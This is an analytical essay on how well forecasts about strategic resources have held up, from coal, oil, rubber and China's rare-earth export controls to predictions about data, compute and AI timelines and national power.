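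The IEA estimates that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. This is best read as an upper limit, because it appears to count the whole value of the cars, aircraft and electronics that contain the magnets, which comes close to assuming that buyers cannot reduce their use. Buyers in 2010 found ways to use less, and some would do so again.

The rules never took full effect. China suspended them for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. It also paused its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In return, the United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 percent, according to China Briefing's *US and China Reach Trade Concessions Following Trump-Xi Meeting*. It also suspended new port fees and a rule extending its export blacklist to companies owned by those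 already on it.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump and Xi Turn Back Clock While China Flexes Its Muscles* concluded that China came out of the dispute stronger. That seems right, but most of what China won was relief from measures the United States had introduced the same year, and a 47 percent tariff remained. The licences clearly helped China stop American pressure, but it is less clear that they could win it something new, such as a change in American policy on Taiwan.

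### How the truce has worked

China did not suspend its April licensing requirements at Busan. The White House said China had promised general licences that would amount to removing its controls, but Teer points out that China never announced this, and it has approved far fewer general licences than buyers hoped.

Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy, counted 33,200 tonnes of Chinese magnet exports in the six months after Busan, more than in the same months of any of the previous four years, but shipments to the United States were lower than in any of those years. By July 2026, shipments to the United States were 20 percent below the 2022 to 2024 average, according to Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce* (2026). In August they were 512 tonnes, 13 percent less than a year earlier, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of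 summit* (2026).

Imports of the materials themselves fell much further. In November 2026 Gracelin Baskaran and Max Martin of CSIS found that American rare-earth imports were still nearly 75 percent below their level before the restrictions, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS* report (2026). This drop is probably larger than the one of about 20 percent because it covers metals and compounds rather than magnets. Americans buy most of their dysprosium and terbium inside finished products, so the 75 percent figure overstates the loss to the whole economy.

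Some companies do need the restricted rare earths. China sent the United States 17 tons of yttrium between April and December 2025, down from 333 tons in the eight months before the restrictions, according to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*. Aerospace companies rationed it and warned that they might have to stop making some products. Worldwide, exports of yttrium, dysprosium and terbium were still down by about half in May 2026, according to Profit's *Trump, Xi to weigh rare earth truce extension* (2026). The recovery in total rare-earth exports hid this fall because these three elements are exported in such small amounts.

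In January 2026 China restricted exports to Japan of goods with military uses, which CSIS interprets as an attempt to deter Japan from supporting Taiwan. Shipments of rare-earth metals and compounds to Japan then dropped sharply, while exports to South Korea reached a record in April, according to the think tank Silverado (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in September 2026 without settling the issue. On 9 November, a day before the one-year pause was due to end, China extended it to 10 January 2027, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The April licensing requirements for the other seven elements remain in force.

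### Why 2010 was a poor guide

Many people concluded from the 2010 episode that this kind of leverage soon disappears. Marian Tupy of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, repeated the argument after Beijing announced new controls in 2025. As summarised in *Global Industry Will Outmaneuver China's Rare Earth Export Controls*, Tupy pointed out that China's share of the industry had fallen from over 90 percent to about 70 percent by 2014.

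That figure can only describe mining, because China still refined more than 90 percent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2023. New mines had opened in Australia and California, but little refining or magnet making had moved with them. When California's Mountain Pass mine reopened in 2018, its new owner, MP Materials, had a Chinese company as a minority shareholder and for years sent most of its concentrate to China for refining. Judged by the number of mines, the danger would have seemed to be shrinking. According to Carnegie China (2025), leverage now depends more on controlling the processing than on owning the resource.

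The end of the first crisis also weakened China's competitors. Companies that built refineries because prices were high could not keep them running once prices fell. According to the IEA, refineries outside China cost about 50 percent more to operate on average, and from 20 to more than 150 percent more to build. American interest in growing rubber similarly faded when the price collapsed in the Depression. In July 2025 the US Defense Department tried to prevent a repeat of Molycorp's bankruptcy by guaranteeing MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for its neodymium and praseodymium for ten years, well above the market price at the time. It also bought $400 million of the company's shares.

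The controls had also changed. The 2010 quotas applied to raw materials, so foreign factories could still buy Chinese magnets. The 2025 licences cover magnets as well, and officials can grant them case by case. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, notes that today's controls have a firm basis in Chinese law, unlike the informal embargo on Japan. Licensing also lets China punish one country while supplying its allies, which gives the allies less reason to pay for alternatives.

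Export restrictions on rare earths can cause shortages much faster than importers can adapt. The patents and export gains that Alfaro and colleagues found built up over several years, but in 2025 factories ran short within weeks. Japan spent heavily on adjustment after 2010 and uses about 30 percent less rare earth than it did then. Its government invested $250 million in Lynas, which in May 2025 became the first company outside China to produce commercial quantities of dysprosium oxide, nearly 15 years after the 2010 embargo and a month after China began requiring the new export licences.

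Tupy may still be right over a decade or more. China's share of refining fell to 85 percent in 2025, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment*. Clayton and colleagues think a supplier with that share has much less power than one with 95 percent. But 85 percent is an average across rare earths, and China is the only large-scale producer of several of the heavy ones, which are the ones it has held back.

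RSIS expects China to use its leverage sparingly, because overuse would push customers to find other suppliers. Resources for the Future's *The Strategic Game of Rare Earths* (2025) uses game theory to argue that China may favour only temporary restrictions. A short restriction can do real damage and end before a new refinery has earned back its cost.

### Magnet supply outside China

The IEA expects demand outside China for magnet rare earths to grow 50 percent by 2035 under current policies. It compares that demand with what existing sites could supply after their planned expansions, and also totals the expected output of existing and announced projects.

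| Stage | Share of 2035 demand outside China that existing sites could meet | Output outside China by 2035, including announced projects, thousand tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | about 50 percent | more than 50 |
| Refining | about 25 percent | less than 40 |
| Metals, alloys and magnets | well below 20 percent | about 18 |

If every project goes ahead, other countries could refine at most about four-fifths of the ore they mine and turn only a third of it into magnets. The rest would presumably still go through China. Covering all the demand would cost about $60 billion over ten years, nearly half of it for refineries. Equipment is another obstacle. Only one company outside China sells machines for the best method of adding dysprosium or terbium to a magnet, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones.

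The United States has made the largest effort. CSIS counts over $7.3 billion in government commitments, and Baskaran told S&P Global that Washington had signed more than 40 agreements on critical minerals, most of them not legally binding. In 2025 the Mountain Pass mine produced 8,900 tons of rare-earth compounds and metals, its highest output in decades but only a third of what Americans used. China supplied 71 percent of US imports. American weapons makers cannot use Chinese rare-earth magnets from 1 January 2027, and CSIS doubted in spring 2026 that they could comply in time.

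The case for paying more for rare earths is strong because they make up a small part of the cost of the products that contain them. The IEA calculates that tripling their price would add only 0.1 percent to the cost of a car. A stockpile covering a year's exposed imports for every country outside China would cost about $200 million net to run. It would have covered the 2025 stoppages, but like the rubber that Jesse Jones was slow to buy, it would have to be in place before shipments stopped.

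## Why were so many of the forecasts wrong?

Most of the famous forecasts since 1865 overestimated strategic resources, but forecasters have also underestimated them. Rare earths, for example, gave China more leverage in 2025 than the 2010 embargo had suggested. The table grades each forecast on its claims about supply, cut-offs and power. A dash means the forecaster made no clear claim of that kind.

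| Forecast | Supply | Cut-off | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| British coal (Jevons, 1865) | Half right | Wrong | Right outcome, mostly the wrong reason |
| Chilean nitrates (Crookes, 1898) | Wrong | – | – |
| American oil (officials, 1909 to 1951) | Wrong | – | – |
| American oil (Hubbert, 1956) | Right about the peak, wrong about what followed | – | – |
| World oil (Carter in 1977 to Deffeyes in 2005) | Wrong | – | – |
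| Soviet oil (CIA, 1977) | Wrong | – | – |
| Uranium for power stations (American officials, early 1970s) | Wrong | – | – |
| Rubber (Eisenhower, 1930; Baruch committee, 1942) | – | Right about the shortage, though rationing averted a collapse | – |
| Japan's oil (American officials, 1941) | – | Right that Japan could not fight for long, wrong that it would give way | – |
| German ball bearings (American planners, 1943) | – | Wrong | – |
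| Uranium ore (Groves, 1945) | – | Wrong by more than a decade | – |
| Steel (Stalin, 1946) | – | – | Wrong |
| Memory chips (Defense Science Board, 1987) | – | Untested | Wrong |
| Russian gas (two German studies, 2022) | – | Wrong | – |
| Rare earths (warnings about China since 2010) | – | Mostly wrong in 2010, right in 2025 | – |

Two of the seven supply forecasts were partly right, and none was fully right. Of the eight cut-off forecasts, one was right, two were mixed, four were wrong and one is untested. Only three forecasters made claims about national power. Of these, only Jevons predicted the outcome correctly, and he gave too much weight to the price of coal.

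### New supply and weaker demand

Most supply forecasters took the amount of a resource as given and asked how long it would last. The economist Julian Simon, who expected raw materials to keep getting cheaper, objects to this in *Why Are Material-Technical Resource Forecasts So Often Wrong?*, a chapter of his book on natural resources. He thinks a useful forecast has to estimate how much producers would supply at each price. A forecast based on reserves can't do that, so it leaves out price, the main reason companies look for more.

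Simon's example is *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 bestseller, which estimated that the world's aluminium would last at most 49 years. The calculation counted only high-grade ore, though aluminium is the most abundant metal in the Earth's crust. Lynch finds the same mistake in the book's oil figure of 455 billion barrels, which included only proved reserves. Estimates of all recoverable oil were then about four times as high.

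High prices led to new supplies of both oil and uranium, but slowly. American oil output took about a decade to double after 2008, and the rich Canadian uranium ore that prospectors found in 1988 came too late for the buyers of the 1970s. Forecasters who said that supply would rise were right, though their critics were often right that it wouldn't happen soon.

Several forecasts failed because people wanted less of the resource than expected. American officials predicted that the country would have about 1,000 nuclear reactors by 2000, but it had 104. Overestimating demand was common in the 1970s. *Long-term electricity market agent based model validation using genetic algorithm based optimization* (2020) summarises a review by Craig and colleagues of energy forecasts from that decade. With one exception, actual energy use in 2000 was at the very bottom of the forecast range, because the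 forecasters had not allowed for shocks like the oil crises, which pushed people to use energy more efficiently.

Lynch argues that the models left out technical progress, so their forecasts would fail even with a later date. Forecasters often admit only to bad timing when their date passes. Estimates of recoverable oil kept rising, which supports Lynch's explanation. It fits Hubbert's forecast of peak American oil production less well, because that forecast held up for decades.

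### Why cut-offs hurt at first and fade later

Economists often describe substitution with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The version with a constant elasticity of substitution is:

output = [s × X^r + (1 − s) × Z^r]^(1/r), where r = (e − 1)/e

X is the supply of the scarce input and Z is everything else, each relative to its level before the cut-off. The scarce input's share of costs before the cut-off is s, and e is the elasticity of substitution.

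Suppose the input makes up 10 percent of costs and a cut-off halves its supply, while everything else stays the same. If the elasticity is 0.1, then r is −9:

0.5^−9 = 512

0.1 × 512 + 0.9 = 52.1

52.1^(−1/9) = 0.64

Output falls by about 36 percent. With an elasticity of 1, the formula reduces to a simple product and output is 0.5^0.1 = 0.93, a fall of about 7 percent. The table also covers two elasticities in between and a more severe cut-off.

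| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in output if half the supply is lost | Fall in output if 90 percent is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36% | 87% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 47% |
| 1 | 7% | 21% |

Elasticity rises with time, so a country that is cut off from a resource in effect moves down the table. It may start near the top row, when factories can run only with the equipment they have, and reach the lower rows after engineers have changed designs and suppliers.

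The top row can't last because the input would become so expensive that almost any alternative would be worth developing. With an elasticity of 0.1 and half the supply gone, its price relative to everything else would rise about 1,000-fold (2^10 = 1,024).

By the same calculation, losing a cheap input can also be dangerous. If its cost share is 1 percent instead of 10 and the elasticity is 0.1, losing half the supply still cuts output by 18 percent, and losing 90 percent cuts it by 83 percent. With an elasticity of 1, the losses would be under 1 percent and about 2 percent. Rare earths are a tiny part of a car's cost, but they caused trouble in 2025 because carmakers had only weeks to adjust.

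This is a simplification. It treats an economy as one factory, holds the other inputs fixed, and ignores stockpiles and new supply, so it probably overstates the damage in any real case. The elasticities are illustrative, and picking the right one is the hard part. (The same is true for AI, where the question is how well better methods can replace chips.)

### Olson on wartime shortages

The economist Mançur Olson reached a similar conclusion without the formula. In a 1963 book he asked how Britain, which depended on imported food more than any other great power, got through the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars without famine. According to a VoxEU column on his work, Olson held that it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury". A rich country uses a lot of its food in inessential ways, and it gives up those uses first when supply falls.

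*Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1* (Broadberry and Vonyó, 2025) examines a case where the simple forecast was badly wrong. Before the war Britain produced 35 percent of the calories it needed and Germany 80 percent, so Germany should have been much safer from blockade. In early 1917 the German navy expected to starve Britain out within six months by sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month. It sank more than that in April, but Britain did not starve.

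The British put merchant ships in convoys, and of the 16,693 ships that sailed in them, 99 percent arrived safely. They bought more food from North America, which shortened voyages, and they stopped replacing buildings and machines, which freed the shipping space that timber and steel had taken up. Farmers ploughed up pasture to grow grain, which yields more calories per acre than livestock. Average consumption stayed above the 3,300 calories a day that an active man needed.

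Germany went hungry in the First World War mostly because its own farms produced less. The army took men and horses, and munitions makers took the nitrates. Officials had farmers kill 9 million pigs to save grain, overlooking the manure that pigs supply. Broadberry and Vonyó calculate that lost imports explain only 27.6 percent of the fall in food consumption. That figure probably understates the blockade's effect, because the blockade also kept out Chilean nitrates, and their calculation attributes some of the loss from the missing fertiliser to German farming.

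Britain also had help from American shipyards, which built many cargo ships. From May 1918 the Allies together were gaining ships faster than submarines sank them. The British case therefore partly shows the value of a rich ally.

Olson applied the same argument to the Schweinfurt raids. German manufacturers had been using ball bearings in many places where plain bearings would do, so they could switch to plain bearings there and save the ball bearings for the machines that needed them. He criticised the planners' models for assuming that every product needs its inputs in fixed proportions, which makes the loss of any one input look crippling.

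He thought economic warfare could sometimes work. He expected substitution to succeed when the country was rich and the cut-off was partial, but gave German synthetic oil in 1944 as a case where it failed, because repeated bombing pushed supply below what the army needed. The table shows the same contrast between losing half of an input and losing 90 percent of it.

### Control moves to the processing plants

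Substitutes usually have to be manufactured, and the plants that make them can become the new chokepoint. Synthetic ammonia ended Germany's dependence on Chilean nitrate, but by 1944 a few factories that bombers could reach made most of its ammonia. Uranium ore turned out to be common, and control shifted to enrichment. New rare-earth mines opened after 2010, but most refining and magnet making stayed in China.

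Analysts who watched only the raw material overestimated some countries' leverage and underestimated others'. Groves thought that controlling ore would delay the Soviet bomb by many years. After 2010, many people saw new mines opening and concluded that China's leverage was disappearing.

Simon made this second error himself. He quotes the geochemist Harrison Brown's 1963 prediction that minerals would one day "cease to play a main role in world economy and politics", and adds that he thinks that time has come. He wrote this in the 1990s, while China was taking over the mining of rare earths. His argument about scarcity still holds, since there is plenty of neodymium in the ground, but a buyer may be unable to get it if the country that refines it refuses to sell.

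Tupy repeated the mistake in 2025. Jesse Jones had made it in 1941, with worse consequences, when he trusted the rubber stockpile. Both expected markets or stockpiles to relieve a supply bottleneck faster than anyone could build the plants. Such forecasts attract less ridicule than predictions of doom, perhaps because nobody notices them until the supply stops.

### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

The best-known test of supply forecasts is a bet between Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who thought population growth would soon exhaust the world's resources. In 1980 Simon let Ehrlich choose any raw materials, and Ehrlich picked $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference if their inflation-adjusted price had risen by 1990, and Ehrlich would pay Simon if it had fallen.

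All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?*, by Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy, finds that the basket's real price fell by 36 percent. The cheque was larger than 36 percent of $1,000, apparently because Ehrlich paid in 1990 dollars and consumer prices had risen by nearly 60 percent.

Researchers have since repeated the bet for other periods, with different results.

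| Who re-ran it | Period and method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | 98 ten-year bets, 1900 to 2007, adjusted for inflation | Ehrlich wins 61.2 percent |
| Kiel and colleagues | 83 twenty-five-year bets, same data | Ehrlich wins 59 percent |
| HumanProgress | 110 ten-year bets, 1900 to 2019, prices relative to blue-collar wages | Simon wins 54.2 percent |
| HumanProgress | 73 of those bets, leaving out wars | Simon wins 69.9 percent |
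| Our World in Data | Each metal separately, decade by decade since 1900 | Roughly even |

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski conclude in *Luck or Skill?* (2009) that Simon was lucky, because the 1980s were one of the worst decades for these metals since 1900. Emmett and Grabowski agree in *Better lucky than good* (2022) that Ehrlich should win more often than not if he chooses his metals carefully.

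Pooley and Tupy get the opposite result mainly by comparing prices with wages. That is a fair measure of what a worker can afford, but wages can rise faster than prices even when a metal isn't becoming more plentiful. Leaving out wars follows the terms of the original bet, which a war would have cancelled, but it also removes the years when strategic resources matter most.

The percentages are less precise than they look because the ten-year bets overlap. A bet from 1950 to 1960 shares nine years with one from 1951 to 1961. The data cover only about ten separate decades, and six heads in ten coin tosses would not be surprising.

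Long-run prices are more informative than the number of wins. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) finds that the five metals cost about as much as in 1900 after inflation, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel a year. *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (Kirchner, 2025) finds a modest upward trend since 1950 in a broader index of 42 commodities, strongly influenced by China's industrialisation after 2000. The evidence counts heavily against Ehrlich's forecast of rapidly rising prices, but only weakly supports Simon's view that prices fall over time.

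A later bet had a clearer result. In 2005, when oil cost about $65 a barrel, the peak-oil author Matthew Simmons bet the journalist John Tierney $5,000 that the price would average at least $200 in 2010. It averaged about $71 in 2005 dollars, according to Reason's *Resource Bet Redux*.

All of these bets are about prices over years. They can't show whether a country could cope with losing its tungsten next month.

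### How accurate are official energy forecasts?

Bets and famous warnings attract attention because they are bold. Government agencies publish routine forecasts every year, and people can check all of them. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) compares the main projections in each of the agency's yearly outlooks since 1994 with what happened, and averages the size of the errors regardless of direction.

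| What the EIA projected for the United States | Average error | Share of projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy consumption | 9.2% | 81.3% |
| Energy used per dollar of GDP | 11.7% | 96.2% |
| Crude oil production | 19.4% | 31.6% |
| Coal consumption | 36.0% | 79.8% |
| Price of imported crude oil, after inflation | 45.6% | 32.8% |

The agency usually expected Americans to use more energy and produce less oil than they did. It almost always overestimated the energy needed per dollar of output, which means it kept underestimating efficiency gains. Part of the overestimate comes from a deliberate assumption in the main projection that Congress will pass no new laws, since new energy laws tend to save energy.

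Forecast errors grow the further ahead a forecast looks. The EIA measures their spread with a method from *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017). One year ahead, the typical error is about 2 percent for total consumption and 6 percent for oil production. Ten years ahead, it is 8 percent and 21 percent. For the oil price, the typical ten-year error is a factor of about 2.2, so a projection of $80 a barrel is roughly consistent with any price from $36 to $179.

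The largest surprise was shale. Every outlook from 1998 to 2018 showed the United States as a net importer of oil and oil products through 2020, but it became a net exporter in late 2019. The IEA made the same mistake in its 2010 outlook, which largely ignored the fracturing of shale. Its chapter on unconventional oil was mostly about sources such as Canadian bitumen. The outlook predicted a 2015 price of around $90 a barrel, adjusted for inflation, but the actual price was about $55, as the Reuters columnist John Kemp points out.

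These errors support the view that forecasters underestimate both new supply and efficiency, but in 2000 the agencies overestimated how much oil the world would produce in 2010. The EIA's results also cover only one country, and its consecutive outlooks share most of their assumptions, so one mistake about shale produces errors in many of them.

### How much can these cases prove?

The record gives some reason to expect that the next forecast of a decisive resource will be wrong too, but less than the number of failures suggests.

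The sample is small. Suppose that forecasts of a supply crisis really come true 30 percent of the time. The chance of seeing no clear success in seven independent forecasts is:

0.7^7 = 8 percent

But four of the seven were about oil, and people who forecast its peak borrowed each other's methods and reserve figures. If the oil forecasts count as one case, only four are independent:

0.7^4 = 24 percent

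The record is compatible with a success rate of 30 percent. For the three power forecasts, the same calculation gives 34 percent, so we can learn very little from them alone.

The record also over-represents famous failures. Writers remember *The Limits to Growth* because it sold millions of copies, but they rarely write about a company that correctly expected tin to become expensive and bought some early. Many shortages had no famous forecast. The rayon that American missiles needed was missing from the official lists in 1988, and few officials had warned about rare earths before 2010. Counting only published alarms leaves out these shortages, which are evidence against the optimists.

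A better sample of forecasts might settle the question, but Muehlhauser looked for one and couldn't find it. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check them, so forecasters had little reason to be accurate. The best data came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' forecasts about politics and economics. Accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected, and too few of the ten-year forecasts had come due to judge them.

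Some warnings may have looked wrong because people acted on them. The evidence for this is strongest for rubber, where the Baruch committee's report helped bring in the rationing that got the United States through 1943. It is weak for British coal and Soviet oil, and the German gas warnings seem to have added a margin of safety at most. Correcting for this would improve the alarmists' record a little. More often, governments reacted to an actual cut-off, as the oil importers did after 1973, and their response made the next one less harmful.

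### Rough base rates

Despite these objections, the record gives some base rates, though they are only starting points. If a half-right supply forecast counts as half a success, the seven in the table add up to one success, a rate of 14 percent. Because failures are over-represented, a reasonable starting estimate seems to be perhaps 20 percent for a forecast that output of a resource will peak, or that the resource will run short for good, by a stated date. Forecasts that a shortage will raise prices for several years deserve more confidence, because new mines and wells take about that long to develop.

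Thirteen of the supply cut-offs in this history actually happened, from Germany's nitrates in 1914 to the closing of Hormuz, counting the two submarine campaigns against British food. Eight caused a serious shortage. The exceptions were the two campaigns against Britain, the ball-bearing raids, and the cut-offs of Japan's rare earths in 2010 and Germany's gas in 2022. But the side that cut off supply got much of what it wanted only about three times, against German fuel in 1944 and, to a lesser extent, in 1973 and 2025.

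A forecast that a cut-off will hurt the target should start at a probability of around 60 percent, and a forecast that it will make the target give way should start at perhaps 25 percent. Both should be higher if the holder controls nearly the whole supply, including processing, and if the target has small stocks. They should be lower if the target is rich, has helpful allies, or had years of warning.

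There are too few forecasts of national power to calculate a success rate. But each one needed a long chain of claims to hold, and the countries that led in steel or memory chips fell behind for reasons that had little to do with either industry.

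## What has been forecast about data, compute and AI power, and what has happened?

The past decade has added several more forecasts about national power, all concerning AI. The first was that data would be the most important resource, and nearly all the later ones have been that compute would be.

### Data as the new oil

People usually credit the British mathematician Clive Humby with the phrase "data is the new oil" in 2006, according to *Data Isn't the New Oil; That Might Be a Good Thing*, an article from the American technology think tank ITIF. Kai-Fu Lee, who had run Google's business in China, turned the comparison into a forecast about countries in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*.

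Lee argued that researchers had already made the main breakthrough, deep learning, and published it for everyone to use. Once a company had competent engineers and enough computing power, he thought, more data would matter more than the most brilliant scientists. China had more internet users than any other country, and their phone payments for meals, taxis and bicycles also recorded what they did offline. Lee estimated the balance between China and the United States in four kinds of AI, both at the time and about five years later.

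| Kind of AI | China–US share, 2018 | Forecast for about 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet services, such as recommendations | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| Business, such as lending decisions | 10–90 | 30–70 |
| Perception, such as face recognition | 60–40 | 80–20 |
| Autonomous machines, such as driverless cars | 10–90 | 50–50 |

Nobody can grade these numbers, because Lee did not say what they were shares of. The reasoning behind them was mostly wrong. Developers trained the chatbots that appeared from late 2022 largely on text that anyone could copy from the web, and records of what Chinese shoppers bought were little help. Every frontier model since 2023 has been American, according to the research group Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score.

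Lee was right that China would be a close rival. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), on Stanford University's annual AI Index, reports 50 leading American models and 30 Chinese ones. It also reports that China is ahead in robots and top research papers.

Data is also hard to withhold. Oil is used up when burned, but ITIF points out that anyone can copy data perfectly at almost no cost. Public text would score close to zero for nationalization in Ding and Dafoe's formula, however important it is. ITIF suggests that chips are more like oil than data is, since a conflict over Taiwan could cut off the supply.

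### Why attention moved to compute

Ben Buchanan of CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, made the case for compute in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020. He described AI as a triad of data, algorithms and computing power. He argued that policymakers paid close attention to data and algorithms, where China did well, but treated computing power as a boring commodity. Yet an algorithm performs trillions of calculations as it learns, he wrote, and needs fast chips to make progress.

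That year OpenAI researchers also published experiments showing that a language model's prediction errors fall smoothly as compute, data and model size increase. Developers could therefore estimate how good a model would be before paying to train it. This gave forecasters a quantity to extrapolate, as Jevons had extrapolated coal consumption.

Compute also looked easier to control than data. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) note in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the American think tank the Carnegie Endowment, that chips are physical objects that governments can track, and that their production depends on a few firms: ASML for chipmaking machines, TSMC for manufacturing and Nvidia for design.

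### Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level

A compute-centric forecast treats compute as the main driver of AI progress or AI power. Most such forecasts about timing use effective compute, which is the physical amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If a developer has four times as much compute as last year and its methods need a third as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown 12-fold.

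In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated when someone would be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. That happens when:

spending on one training run × operations per dollar ≥ operations needed

Cotra estimated the operations needed by comparison with biology. A human brain performs perhaps 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood, and all the nervous systems in evolutionary history perhaps 10^41. She spread her probabilities over this enormous range. She also expected compute per dollar to double about every two and a half years, better methods to halve the compute needed every two to three years, and spending to double about every two years after reaching $1 billion for a single run in 2025. If methods take two and a half years, the three trends add up to:

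1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2 = 1.3 doublings a year

At that rate, developers can afford ten times as much effective compute every 2.6 years. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's compute therefore moves the forecast date by less than three years, and errors in the growth rates matter more. Cotra's median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, used a similar framework in 2023 to estimate how long the last stage would take, from AI that could do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. His median estimate was about three years. He expected this stage to be short because AI would help improve chips and methods, which would make the next AI better.

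Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe the same feedback month by month in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents take over coding and then AI research during 2027. They thought 2027 the most likely year for this, though their median dates were somewhat later. A supplement forecast that the world's AI compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year, from the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

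The group has since built a model that forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. The forecast depends on an estimate of how much effective compute is needed to reach that point. At first the group based this estimate on the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what length would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate the extra speed that AI gives engineers. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the extra speed is 0.5. If that doubles every six months, it reaches 4 after a year and a half, and engineers then work five times as fast as they would without AI.

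### Forecasts of which country will lead

Buchanan claimed that compute gave the United States leverage over its rivals, but gave no date or amount. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was much more specific in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected effective compute to keep growing about tenfold a year, with roughly a threefold gain from more chips and another threefold from better methods. He thought this made it plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's work by 2027. He forecast that hundreds of millions of automated researchers would then compress a decade of progress into a year or less and produce superintelligence, and that a country even a few months ahead at that point could gain a decisive military advantage.

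Aschenbrenner feared that the United States could lose because China would steal the methods and then build power stations and data centres faster. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, China generated a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and now generates nearly two and a half times as much.

The Carnegie paper argues that the location of data centres matters because AI will drive growth, military capability and research, and a government can tax, inspect and regulate the data centres on its own soil. Hosting them also gives a country some leverage over others. The paper suggests that a country that could credibly take even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute offline could hurt other countries much as an oil producer can.

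To forecast which countries will attract data centres, Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt site in each of ten countries, excluding China. The United Arab Emirates ranks first and the United States second, because both build quickly. A year's delay would cut about $550 million from the roughly $10 billion lifetime value of an American site, a larger loss than doubling the price of electricity would cause. The same delay would drop the United States to fifth.

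They concede that a host country does not automatically control the models a foreign company trains there. Their historical evidence is weaker than they suggest. They say the combustion engine made oil a defining resource of the twentieth century and that railways had done the same for steel and coal, but the Soviet Union led the world in oil and steel production and still collapsed.

### Growth in compute and spending

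Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4 in 2025, an increase of about 4.4-fold a year. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

| Forecast | What it predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
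| Cotra, 2020 | A $1 billion training run by 2025 | About half that for Grok 4 |
| *AI 2027* supplement, 2025 | About 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025 | About 20 million |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | About $500 billion of AI investment in 2026 | Almost $1 trillion |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | $60 billion at most, as of spring 2026 |

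The 20 million comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or a quarter of the world's total. The investment figure is Carnegie's estimate for data centres worldwide. Investment has grown faster than Aschenbrenner expected, while several earlier resource forecasters overestimated demand.

The revenue figure comes from *How did Leopold do*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum that calls revenue the clearest miss. The miss has since narrowed considerably. Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. With OpenAI and the other companies included, the industry's annual rate has probably passed $100 billion, a few months later than forecast.

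Training runs can't grow faster than the supply of chips indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic have been taking a growing share of the world's compute, but once they hold most of it, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Investment is already near $1 trillion a year, so making the total grow faster would take dramatic economic changes. Forecasts that extrapolate training compute into the 2030s therefore depend on growth continuing, as Jevons's coal table did.

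### Capability against the forecast dates

The clearest evidence on timing comes from the authors of *AI 2027*, who have graded themselves. In February 2026 AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and in July the group raised this to about 75 percent. The scenario covers the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027. If all of it slipped at the same rate:

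33 / 0.65 = 51 months, which ends in mid-2029

33 / 0.75 = 44 months, which ends in late 2028

The forecasters pushed their dates later during 2025. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, because models were completing longer tasks sooner than expected.

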